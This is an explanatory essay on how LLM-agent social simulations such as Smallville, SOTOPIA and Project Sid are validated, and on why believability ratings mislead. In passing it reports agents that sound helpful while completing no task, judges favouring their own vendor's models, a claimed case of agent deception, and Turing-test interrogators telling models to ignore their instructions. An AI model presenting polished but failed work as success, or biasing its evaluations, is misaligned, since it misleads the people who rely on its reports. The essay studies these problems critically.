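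Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating the cafe, with help from Maria. Maria also invited Klaus, whom she had a crush on. Five of the twelve invited agents came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The model generated these explanations during the interviews, so they may not be the actual reasons the agents stayed away.

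The study had no records from a real town, so there is no way to tell whether any of these numbers is realistic. Half of the residents knew about the party after two days, which might be fast or slow for news that a cafe owner tells her customers. Larooij and Törnberg point out a similar problem with judging whether an agent acts in line with its profile. A proper test would compare the agent with the person it represents, but agents like Klaus aren't based on real people.

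The numbers also come from one run, and Larooij and Törnberg compare relying on a single run to drawing conclusions from a single case study. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same town several times with a cheaper system that reuses old plans and condenses memories. Between 12 and 17 agents heard about the party, and between 4 and 12 heard about Sam. This is not a replication, because their system differs from the original. Still, the threefold range for Sam suggests that the original figure of eight could easily have been different.

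News in Smallville travels by conversation, so the counts also depend on how readily agents start talking. In the original program, the language model answered true or false to determine whether an agent would begin a conversation. *Infected Smallville* (2025), a study of how the agents respond to the threat of disease, replaced this step because it was too sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Park and colleagues left comparisons between different models and settings to future work.

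The researchers didn't script the invitations, the decorating or Maria's date, but they had given Isabella the intention to hold a party, with a time and place, and had given Maria her crush. When Yu and colleagues repeatedly ran a three-agent version of the town, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity, and their behavior closely followed their profiles. Klaus and Maria both have lunch at the cafe by design, and Isabella is there with instructions to invite as many people as possible, so it is not surprising that they heard about the party.

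Park and colleagues list several kinds of erratic behaviour from the two days. As agents learned about more places, some chose odd ones, such as the bar for lunch. Others walked into an occupied dorm bathroom, because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people and the agents had no information that this one was for one person. A few went into shops after closing time. The researchers thought that better descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably fix these mistakes.

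The agents' formality and agreeableness are a bigger problem for anyone interested in the community. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and eventually said she was very interested in literature. The researchers suspected that this behavior came from instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. If so, some of the town's apparent social life may be a result of that training. The training might also explain why four agents said they were interested in the party and then didn't go, though the study did not test this.

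### What the authors claimed and what readers took from it

Park and colleagues claimed to have built "believable simulacra of human behavior" and shown that observation, planning and reflection each make agents more believable. The interviews support the second claim for answers to questions, with the reservations above about how the researchers removed each component. The two-day run shows that a group of these agents can pass on news and meet at the right place and time without a script for each step. The researchers also mention testing social science theories as a possible use, but they advise designers to use the agents alongside real people, not in their place.

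In PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'*, Park said the team had set out to make realistic, coherent game characters and that people could think of them as "caricatures of our lives". He was more ambitious when he told Stanford HAI, "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." The study had no group of humans against which to check this prediction. In his 2024 lecture, Park called believable agents only plausible simulacra and said he was "not sure" whether anyone had shown simulated groups to be accurate. By then the same team had turned to testing agents against about 1,000 real people, work summarised in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025).

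Later accounts make the party sound more impressive than it was. PC Gamer wrote that "the invitees arrived", though seven of the twelve did not. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Park recalls Isabella thinking that a party would be a good idea and Klaus asking out his crush. In the paper, the researchers gave Isabella the idea, and Maria asked Klaus.

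Academic readers have also claimed more than the evidence supports. *Infected Smallville* presents the party as an example of the agents' ability to simulate "realistic and complex social behaviors". *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a study of incivility among simulated agents, says it is well established that language models can credibly simulate human social behaviour, and cites Smallville in support. Even Larooij and Törnberg, who criticise how the field validates its models, write that the agents began to reproduce human-like social dynamics. These descriptions are not absurd, but the study measured believability only in the interviews and never compared the town with a human one.

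*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some agents showed deception or stubbornness, which the original study does not list among its results. A reader could take two of the original study's sample conversations for evidence of deception. Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and thinks he is out of touch, while John tells a user that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. Tom may be two-faced or may have changed his mind, John may have invented the agreement, or the two conversations may be inconsistent.

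## How are later simulations judged, and when is believability enough?

Few researchers who built simulated societies after Smallville repeated its interviews. Some had people or language models judge the agents in other ways, some argued that the results resembled familiar social behaviour, and some compared the results with human data. Larooij and Törnberg's review of 35 such studies shows how common each approach was up to March 2025.

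### What 35 studies counted as validation

Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, which returned 209 results, and checked the reference lists of the papers they kept. They included only studies that used language models to produce the behaviour of several interacting agents and that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. These criteria excluded software for completing tasks and agents that answer questions in isolation, such as the later interview-based agents from Park's team. One person classified all 35 papers, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation.

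They separated each paper's main validation methods from its supporting ones. Some papers had more than one main method, so the main-method column adds up to more than 35.

| What the researchers checked the simulation against | Type | Main | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements by experts, crowdworkers or language models | Subjective | 12 | 2 |
| Well-known social patterns, compared loosely | Subjective | 14 | 6 |
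| Earlier models, compared informally | Subjective | 1 | 3 |
| Data from people, such as posts or experimental results | Objective | 12 | 4 |
| The simulation itself, for example under changed settings | Objective | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier models, compared statistically | Objective | 1 | 2 |

Larooij and Törnberg's review found that 22 of the 35 studies relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 of those used nothing else. Only 14 studies used judges at all, so the 22 can't all have relied mainly on believability ratings. The preprint could easily be misread that way, because it introduces the same two figures by calling on-the-face "believability" the most common technique. The published version uses the more careful term "subjective assessments".

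The preprint also has a table that marks every method each paper used. Of the 15 studies with only subjective checks, five, including Smallville, used judges. The other ten only compared their results with known patterns. Orlando and colleagues, for example, tested whether their simulated network reproduced the friendship paradox, the fact that people on average have fewer friends than their friends do. They measured this property without having anyone rate how believable the network looked.

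Studies that used judges didn't always ask them about believability. In a simulation of world wars, experts assessed whether each country's decisions fitted its national profile. In other studies, people tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Yu and colleagues reused Smallville's evaluation but replaced the human ratings with a five-point questionnaire, in which GPT-4 rated whether the agents' activities and dialogue came from a human or an AI.

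A second coder might have changed some of these counts. For instance, the table lists a trust-game study by Xie and colleagues under judges, while the text describes it among the comparisons with human experiments.

Sixteen studies did compare their agents with human data, as a main or supporting method. Larooij and Törnberg argue that even these studies often checked the wrong thing. For example, a simulation meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects social media users might be tested on whether its posts match the style of real ones, when the relevant test is whether its agents share posts and form ties as real users do.

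### Believability in conversation

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes believability as one of seven scores in a test of social skill. Two characters, each with a private goal, talk for up to 20 turns. For example, one may want to buy an antique chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. The believability score, from 0 to 10, reflects how naturally an agent behaves and how well its actions fit its character profile.

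The researchers also had people play the characters, so this score has the human baseline that many others lack. These are the results for the 20 hardest tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Player | Believability | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a human partner | 9.25 | 4.85 |
| Human, with GPT-4 as partner | 9.15 | 5.95 |
| Human, with a human partner | 9.10 | 6.15 |

People were significantly better than GPT-4 at reaching their goals, but their believability scores were almost the same. Ratings by human annotators showed similar trends. Yet GPT-4 and people behaved quite differently. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and repeated the other speaker's point before answering. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, while people started at about $400. A simulation of bargaining could therefore score above 9 for believability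 and still produce the wrong prices.

The score does reflect larger failures. In conversations between models, GPT-4 averaged 9.28 and the much weaker MPT-30b-chat averaged 6.17, partly because the weaker model struggled to stay in character. But as a judge of believability, GPT-4 was only a moderate substitute for humans. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.45 for characters played by models and 0.27 for characters played by people, compared with 0.71 and 0.78 for goal completion. The correlations for believability may be lower partly because its scores bunch near the top and so vary little.

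Later projects still report a believability score but changed what it measures. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) instructs human raters to look for confused identities and needless repetition, and not to rely heavily on logical soundness. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) follows agents through a chain of conversations and uses believability to measure consistency. Its evaluator deducts five points for each checklist item the agent fails, down to a minimum of zero. An agent that would otherwise have scored 9 gets 4 after one failure, so a conversation that scores 4 here might have scored highly on the original test.

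### Believability as knowledge of a character

SimulateBench, the question-based test by Xiao and colleagues, has a language model play one of 65 characters from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Friends*. The model receives a profile averaging 3,277 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers multiple-choice questions about the character. Its consistency score is the share of answers that are correct. GPT-4 scored highest of the ten models, at 0.77.

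To measure robustness, the researchers change one detail of the profile, such as the character's age, adjust the questions to match, and test the model again. They then calculate how much its accuracy varies between versions:

*relative variation = σ / μ*

Here μ is the average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation, so a lower result means a steadier model. When the age changed, GPT-4 had an average accuracy of 0.757 and a relative variation of 0.01. The much smaller Vicuna-7B was slightly steadier, with a relative variation of 0.006, but its average accuracy was only 0.457.

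Every SimulateBench question includes the option that there isn't enough information to answer, which is correct whenever the profile doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4 got at least 97% of the answerable questions right in every category, but on questions about relationships it identified only 6% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-3.5, playing Homer Simpson, answered that he was Christian, which was marked wrong because his profile didn't mention religion. The Simpsons go to church in the series, so a viewer would probably find that answer more believable than the one the benchmark counts as correct. SimulateBench measures how closely a model sticks to a profile. That is useful to anyone who wants a model to follow a character description they have written, but an audience may care about other things.

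### Roles and converts in Minecraft

For *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran much larger simulations of agents living in the building game Minecraft, and reported that the agents developed specialised roles and spread a religion. Larooij and Törnberg place the project among those that rely on a general similarity to human behaviour, without rigorous benchmarks.

To study roles, Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes and repeated this three times. The agents all had the same personality and instruction to survive and build an efficient village. They set new goals every five to ten seconds. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each agent's goals and assigned it a role, such as farmer, miner or guard. The number of roles is therefore a count of GPT-4o's labels for what the agents intended. Altera notes that some goals fit more than one label.

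Altera also looked at what the agents did. Farmers gathered seeds and guards built fences, so the roles were more than wording. When the company removed the module that tracks other agents' goals and intentions, roles no longer lasted and the agents became more alike. This is good evidence that the module produces specialisation in this village. It is weaker evidence of how people come to divide up work, especially because every agent began with the locations of a farm, minerals and an animal pasture in its memory.

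The evidence about religion is weaker. It comes from one run with 500 agents, 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera gave the priests a strong motivation to convert others. It counted agents as direct converts once they said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts once they said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An indirect convert could later become a direct one, but Altera never downgraded an agent's status.

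By that rule, an agent that told a priest it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one that talked about dinner might count as an indirect one. Altera reports that the number of converts rose steadily for two hours, but the total could not have fallen. The count shows that talk about the religion spread from the priests to other agents. To measure belief, the researchers would have needed to check what agents said about the religion or whether they acted differently because of it.

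Altera's tax experiment used a better measure, the share of its possessions each agent put into a community chest, which counts actions instead of words. Agents paid about 20%, as the law required. In one run they voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. In a control condition, the researchers blocked changes to the law, and payments stayed level. The results still describe only these agents. Altera acknowledges that its agents learned about human institutions from their training text, so the experiment cannot show how something like democracy would arise without that knowledge.

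### Scoring a simulated world as a story

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, make no claim that their simulated worlds resemble real ones. They score them as stories. Their benchmark starts from Smallville, a historical game world and seven published plays. One character is controlled by a fixed sequence of choices, and the system being tested decides what happens next over 20 steps. Twelve models, 12 designs and 42 starting situations gave 6,048 stories, each with three measures:

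- Generation Coverage is the percentage of planned steps that the system produces.
- Consistency depends on how long a story lasts before it first contradicts itself. An event can be implausible without being a contradiction.
- Richness depends on how often something meaningful happens and how varied those developments are.

The formula for Richness is

*R = 100 × √(Q × B)*

where Q is the frequency of meaningful developments and B is their breadth, each between 0 and 1. A story with Q = 0.9 and B = 0.4 scores 60. An ordinary average would give it 65, so the formula penalises a story in which a great deal happens but always of the same kind.

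Language models do the scoring. Their judgments about contradictions matched human ones 85.7% of the time, and their Richness scores correlated with human scores at 0.86. Among the six leading models, giving each character its own agent raised Richness by 14.6 points compared with a single storyteller but lowered Consistency by 2.7, a trade-off that may suit a game designer. A test of only ten steps would have missed 56% of the contradictions that these six models had produced by step 20.

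A quiet, repetitive week in Smallville would get a low Richness score, however closely it resembled real life.

### Where a convincing simulation is enough

Many uses of simulated societies do not require a forecast. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* and divided the uses into four tiers. The "fluency fallacy" in the title is people's failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when an agent explains both fluently.

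| Use | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Serious games and other interactive environments | Valuable, with safeguards against false information |
| Exploring ideas | Defensible if the results pass minimum checks |
| Explaining causes | Only with a language model inside an explicit, inspectable simulation |
| Forecasting exact figures | Unsupported by current methods |

The boundaries rest on argument and on the reviewed literature, and Taillandier and colleagues did not test them by experiment.

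Believability is most clearly enough in entertainment, where the aim is to convince an audience. A serious game, which aims to teach or train as well as entertain, needs more. Taillandier and colleagues warn that an agent may convincingly give learners false information, and cite research that found stereotyped role-play in educational simulations. They recommend checking facts against reliable sources and keeping a person involved.

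Accurate facts may not be enough for rehearsal, because trainees also learn how other people are likely to respond. Someone who practised bargaining against GPT-4 in *SOTOPIA* would meet buyers who sometimes open with their target price, and might then be surprised by a real buyer. Practice with a believable agent can still help a nervous beginner work out what to say. But if a course's designers promise better results with real customers or patients, they need to test trainees with real people.

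Design prototypes need plausibility more than accuracy. Suppose a designer fills a planned online forum with simulated members and finds a thread in which they bully a newcomer without breaking any rule. One plausible case is enough to expose the gap in the rules, so the designer can fix it without knowing how often such bullying would happen. But if the simulated members behave well, the designer can't conclude that the forum is safe, because the agents may be more polite than its future users. The designer also can't use the number of bullying threads to decide how many moderators to hire.

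### Exploration, explanation and forecasts

A simulation can also suggest a hypothesis to test later. Larooij and Törnberg, despite their criticism, think generative simulations may be most useful for early theorising and trying out ideas quickly. Believability is of limited use here. It can help a researcher discard nonsense, but it may also lead them to discard a surprising result that is true.

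Taillandier and colleagues insist that calling a study exploratory doesn't excuse it from scrutiny. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The overall pattern persists across repeated runs and different settings for randomness.
2. It survives rewording of the instructions and character descriptions.
3. It appears with language models from different families.
4. The study ends with a proposition that others can test without the simulation, for example in a survey or a field study.

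A simulation could meet the first three conditions and still be wrong about people. If developers train all their models to be agreeable, simulated neighbours may settle their disputes in every run, under every wording and with every model, even where real neighbours would not. Only the fourth condition leads to a check against human behaviour. A study is no longer exploratory once a researcher reports the pattern itself as a finding about people.

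Repeated runs also cost money. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a simple simulation with 100 agents and 100 steps cost $5 using OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. For a more capable model, they estimated $100 a run and half a million dollars in total. However, 1,000 runs at that price would cost $100,000. Either total helps explain why so many studies report a single run.

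For research into causes, Taillandier and colleagues would confine the language model to part of a conventional agent-based model. In their example, which nobody has yet built, farmers decide how much to irrigate during a drought. The language model scores a farmer's attitude to irrigating, the neighbours' influence, and the farmer's sense of control. A fixed formula combines the scores into an intention between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the crop's daily water requirement. With an intention of 0.6 and a requirement of 200 cubic metres, the farmer tries to use 120. If the farm pond holds only 80, the simulation limits the farmer to 80.

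This design makes the assumptions visible and prevents anyone from using water that isn't there, but the farmer's intention may still be wrong. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "physics washing" for the mistake of trusting simulated behaviour because the physical part of the model is rigorous. They would compare the language model's scores with surveys of farmers, and total water use with meter readings. They would also replace the language model with a simple rule. If the results stay the same, the rule explains them as well as the language model does.

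Farmers and water managers would still judge whether the agents' decisions look reasonable, but they would work from a timeline of soil moisture, restrictions and water use. They would not see the agents' written explanations, because fluent prose might mislead them.

Taillandier and colleagues reject using present language-model simulations for exact forecasts, such as the result of an election, because their output depends too much on wording, chance and biases in the training data. They leave open whether better models could overcome this problem or whether it is inherent in predicting the next word.

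## What sways a judge besides accuracy?

Fluent prose, a coherent story, a familiar stereotype, and a weak comparison can all raise a rating without making a simulation more accurate. So can the rater's beliefs about people and machines, and the rater's ignorance of the person being simulated. The evidence is much better for some of these confounds than for others.

### Fluent prose

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if it is easy to process, and that a computer system is more competent if it is articulate. Taillandier and colleagues apply both findings to simulated agents. They suspect that subject experts without modelling experience are especially easy to mislead, but have not tested this.

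In the most relevant experiment, *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had language models play customers and talk to AI customer-service agents about retail orders and flights. A program then checked whether the agent had done what the customer needed, mostly by looking at the shop's or airline's database. In one part of the study, they ran the same model in twelve configurations, four of which they had deliberately impaired. Three people rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 7 for satisfaction, without knowing which configuration had produced them or whether the task had succeeded.

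| Configuration | Tasks completed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-configured versions | 63–68% | 3.24–4.15 |
| Three versions with severe limits on message length | 0–20% | 2.69–3.12 |
| One version stopped after six steps | 0% | 4.64 |

The raters marked down the versions whose messages broke off midway. The version that ran out of steps wrote helpful-sounding messages but never completed a task, and it still outscored all three well-configured versions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because a conversation that stops early also gives raters less chance to see something go wrong. The sample was also small, with about a dozen conversations per configuration, assuming an even split.

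### What judges expect of people and machines

Polished prose can count against a program if the judge is trying to spot a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025) used Turing's original format, with an interrogator, a person and a machine. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 284 psychology undergraduates and online workers.

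The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. Both told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of games without the persona and in 73% with it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 38% and 56%. Interrogators took ELIZA, a 1960s program, for the human in 23% of games.

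The added instructions gave GPT-4.5 a persona, and that alone raised its score by 37 percentage points. With the persona, it beat its human rivals nearly three times out of four, much as the winning bots in the BotPrize outscored people. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a participant fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if the researchers had asked them to play the same introverted teenager.

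A persona doesn't necessarily help a model predict people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models personas based on the demographics and personality traits of 391 people in the UK. These participants had stated their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, and the researchers compared each one with the simulated version. The personas had no consistent effect on accuracy. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of persona, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that researchers can't assume a prompt that makes a model more convincing also makes it more accurate.

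Jones and Bergen later repeated their test with 15-minute games, and interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Every language model had the persona prompt, so the replication confirms that models can pass but doesn't retest the persona's effect.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish in May 2026, expecting judges to do better in a language with less training text. Thirty-six judges put written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the answers. In the final verdicts, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Among those who decided, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was about 35% to 67%, so the judges may have had some ability that this small study could not detect.

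The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model had written its own role prompt at the researchers' request, and the prompt called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders struggled to talk like members of the group. Judges in the Finnish test did somewhat better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models or for signs of a personal life.

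Unlike in some other recent tests, people in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) could pick out the AI participants, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. Segersven and Henttonen had removed that clue in their test by telling the model how long the human's answer was.

Using better-informed raters may not solve the problem. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but the later three-party tests showed no consistent effect. Software can find differences that people miss. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that model-written text remained clearly distinguishable from human text even after calibration, especially in its emotional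 tone. Such differences may not matter for a given simulation, but a judge's failure to notice them is poor evidence that they don't exist.

### Knowing the person, or only the type

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that passing as human does not show that a model can imitate a particular person. A judge who has never met that person can assess only whether a reply sounds like something that kind of person might say.

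Guo, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Individual Turing Test* (2026), using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They built five simulations of the volunteer from a small language model and sampled 60 questions, half about daily life and half about personal opinions. Raters saw the volunteer's real answer mixed with the simulated ones and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven raters had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had only a basic profile covering work, education and demographics.

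The friends ranked the real answers first most often. The strangers significantly preferred one simulation's answers to the real ones. That simulation could search the volunteer's old messages but had no extra training on them, and the friends ranked simulations of this kind last. A developer who tested only on strangers could therefore have chosen one of the worst versions. However, there was only one volunteer, and the significance tests appear to treat many rankings by the same few raters as independent.

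One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer answered "Big cities" and talked about meeting all kinds of people. The answer from the strangers' favourite simulation leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger couldn't tell from a basic profile which answer was real.

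Friends don't always do well either. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), ten groups of three people who knew each other played a game in which one person imitated another and the third had to tell them apart. They chatted for up to ten minutes about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could explain, and those who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average. The rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the topic, so the guessers may have had little opportunity to use what they knew about each other.

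Stereotypes probably matter most when the rater knows nothing else. If a rater has a firm idea of what bakers are like, a typical answer from Rosa will sound more convincing than an unusual one, even if the unusual one came from a real baker. The strangers' choices in Guo and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but the study didn't measure how stereotyped the answers were. Xiao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 made Homer Simpson a Christian because his profile described him as white, but that is about how a model fills gaps, not how people rate the result. A direct test would be to pair real but unusual answers with invented typical ones and ask raters which they believe.

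### Coherence

A rater who reads only a transcript can check whether its events are consistent with one another, but not whether they are realistic. If everyone in Rosa's town remembers the invitation and all twenty residents come to the party, the story is consistent, but the attendance may still be far higher than it would be in a real town.

Coherence could easily affect a comparison between two simulators. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found that how well agents kept to an assigned personality varied considerably with the conversation and with which models were paired. But there is little direct evidence on how coherence affects human judges. In the Finnish test, judges relied on consistency with earlier answers in only 9 of 178 verdicts, and 5 of those 9 were wrong. A direct test would vary coherence while keeping accuracy fixed.

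### Compared with what?

A simulation can also rank well because it is compared with a weak alternative. In Smallville, the full system ranked above crowdworkers who were playing characters they had only just learned about.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested the same system against two kinds of opponent. The system imitated the study's lead author, using ten years of his messages, and his friends and colleagues were the judges. They chose the system over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds (70%), and over the author himself in 7 of 20 (35%). Neither figure differs reliably from chance, and with so few rounds the gap between them could also be luck, but the design shows why researchers need to report the opponent along with the score.

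The test's format also affects the judge's verdict. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to one partner, human or machine, and judged whether that partner was human. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. GPT-4 looks successful compared with a coin toss or ELIZA, but less so compared with real people. In this two-party format, a judge who calls everyone human gives the machine a perfect score. A three-party format prevents this by making the judge choose between a person and a machine.

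### Language models as judges

A language model can score thousands of transcripts cheaply. *GAUGE* shows why agreement with human ratings isn't enough to justify using one, although researchers often rely on it.

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two LLM judges with three human raters on 150 customer-service conversations. The judges' scores correlated with human satisfaction at 0.846 and 0.827, where 1 would mean both ranked the conversations in the same order. The human raters agreed with one another about as closely, at 0.85. By the usual standard, both judges were excellent substitutes for human raters.

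Human satisfaction did not reliably correlate with whether the agent had completed the task (the correlation was −0.147). The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters, or 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150 conversations. With only 40 conversations, though, the true failure rate when raters were satisfied could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. The raters also scored respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these scores rose reliably with success.

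A judge's agreement with people can't establish that its ratings are valid, because a judge that closely matches human ratings will also reproduce their mistakes. The agreement also doesn't determine how the judge's ratings correlate with success. If a judge correlates with human ratings at 0.846, and human ratings correlate with success at −0.147, the judge's correlation with success could mathematically be anything from −0.65 to 0.40. If nobody has compared the human ratings with success, the judge's agreement with them puts no limits on that correlation.

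Another kind of judge did better on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations. It saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the shop's or airline's systems, and its instructions prioritized following policy and resolving the task. The agent had failed in 20% of the conversations this judge accepted, compared with 40.2% overall. Given one successful and one failed conversation, it would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time. A judge that saw only the dialogue and rated how it felt would do so 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the better result to the judge's access to evidence, but its instructions were also different, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

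The better judge's average scores ranked 25 versions of various models in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents had similar success rates, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Judges may also favour their own company's models. Relative to a GPT judge's scores, a Claude judge's scores were about 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on the seven-point scale.

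These results come from customer service, where a database can show whether the agent succeeded. A judge of a simulated town usually has only the transcript, which doesn't show how many real residents would have come to the party. Language models may also be no better than people at recognising humanlike behaviour. In the Turing Hotel experiment, AI judges were right only 46.9% of the time and did worse than the human participants. The human interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games did best when they typed nonsense or told the other side to ignore its instructions, and an LLM judge reading a finished transcript can't do either.

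### What a two-point lead is worth

An invented example shows how much of an apparent advantage can come from a confound. Suppose each simulator's rating is the sum of its accuracy and its polish, which are independent. Across simulators, accuracy has a variance of 1 and polish a variance of 3, so ratings have a variance of 4. If simulator A scores 2 points higher than simulator B, how much more accurate should we expect A to be?

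Accuracy accounts for a quarter of the variance in ratings, so on average it accounts for a quarter of the gap:

*expected accuracy gap = 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5*

The other 1.5 points come from polish. If accuracy and polish both follow bell curves, there is about a one-in-three chance that A is less accurate than B.

The calculation assumes that accuracy and polish add up, that the expected accuracy gap grows in proportion to the rating gap, and that A and B are ordinary members of the population the variances came from. It also ignores random differences between raters. Hiring more raters would reduce the effect of those differences but wouldn't remove the effect of polish, because every rater sees it.

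If accuracy and polish are correlated, the formula needs their covariance *c*, which is the correlation multiplied by √3 here:

*expected accuracy gap = 2 × (1 + c) / (4 + 2c)*

| Correlation between accuracy and polish | Expected accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.63 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 |

A positive correlation between polish and accuracy makes the rating more informative. This could happen if a better language model both writes better and predicts people better. Even a perfect correlation raises the expected gap only to 0.73, because polish still varies more than accuracy. If the correlation is strongly negative, the higher-rated simulator is probably the less accurate one. Designers might cause this by making agents agree to everything so that they seem more charming.

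Nobody has measured these variances for simulated societies, so the half point is only an illustration. Researchers could reduce the problem by making the simulators' transcripts equally polished before anyone rates them, for example by rewriting both in the same plain style. If that worked perfectly, any remaining gap in this example would be due entirely to accuracy.

### What raters do notice

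Human raters do catch real failures. Smallville's raters ranked the version without a memory stream last, and weaker models in *SOTOPIA* lost points when they fell out of character. In the customer-service experiment, raters gave low scores to the versions whose messages broke off. Interrogators in the 15-minute Turing tests identified the human 83% of the time when the other participant was ELIZA, so they were clearly paying attention.

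Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain why their models passed, although a superficial mistake can make a machine fail. To pass a three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks slang was enough, since the interrogators could ask whatever they liked. But the interrogators were still comparing the answers with their own idea of a person.

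Raters can catch a contradiction or a forgotten event only if they see both the resident's behavior and the earlier events it conflicts with. A rater who has read that two residents are old friends will mark one down for greeting the other as a stranger. A rater who hadn't searched Rajiv's memories could easily miss the problem with his vague answer about the Smallville election. Showing raters more of the record, or pointing them to the relevant events, should help them catch such mistakes, but it wouldn't show them how often real people forget.

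A low rating is therefore often a good reason to look for a fault. A high rating shows that the raters didn't notice one, which is more informative if they had enough evidence to find one.

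## Can every scene be believable and the simulation still be wrong?

Some errors in a simulation don't appear in any one scene, so a rater can read every line carefully and still miss them. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A rater who reads a transcript judges whether its events could happen.
2. Rare events can happen as well as common ones, so a believable transcript may show either.
3. A prediction about people concerns how often something happens, how much it varies, or what would change it.
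4. A simulator can therefore produce nothing but believable transcripts and still make wrong predictions.

### Ten thefts in twenty groups

Suppose that groups of ten people each share a storeroom for a month. Somebody steals from it in 10% of real groups but in 50% of simulated ones. Every simulated thief has a motive and an opportunity, and the months without a theft are just as well written.

We would expect a theft in 10 of 20 simulated groups, compared with 2 of 20 real groups. A reader can't detect this difference from one transcript, because a month without a theft is unremarkable and so is a month with one, which happens in one real group in ten. Someone who reads all 20 transcripts can count the groups with a theft, but 10 may seem reasonable unless they know the real rate. If they know it, the error is obvious, because 10 or more of 20 real groups would have a theft only about seven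 times in a million.

Smaller errors are hard to see even with reference data. If the simulated rate were 20%, we would expect four thefts in 20 runs, and 20 real groups would produce four or more about 13% of the time by chance.

People have some sense of how common things are. If every simulated group had a murder, a rater who read several transcripts would complain. But each rater in the Smallville study saw the life of only one agent, and few people could say whether theft happens in 10% or 30% of shared storerooms. A perfectly accurate simulator could also lose points for including events that happen in real life but that nobody would believe in a story.

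### The right average with too little variation

A simulation can match a real average and still be misleading. Suppose that each month, nine real groups in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses ten items, while every simulated group loses exactly one. The average is one item per group in both cases, but anyone who used the simulation to decide how much insurance to buy would not see that a group can lose ten items in a month.

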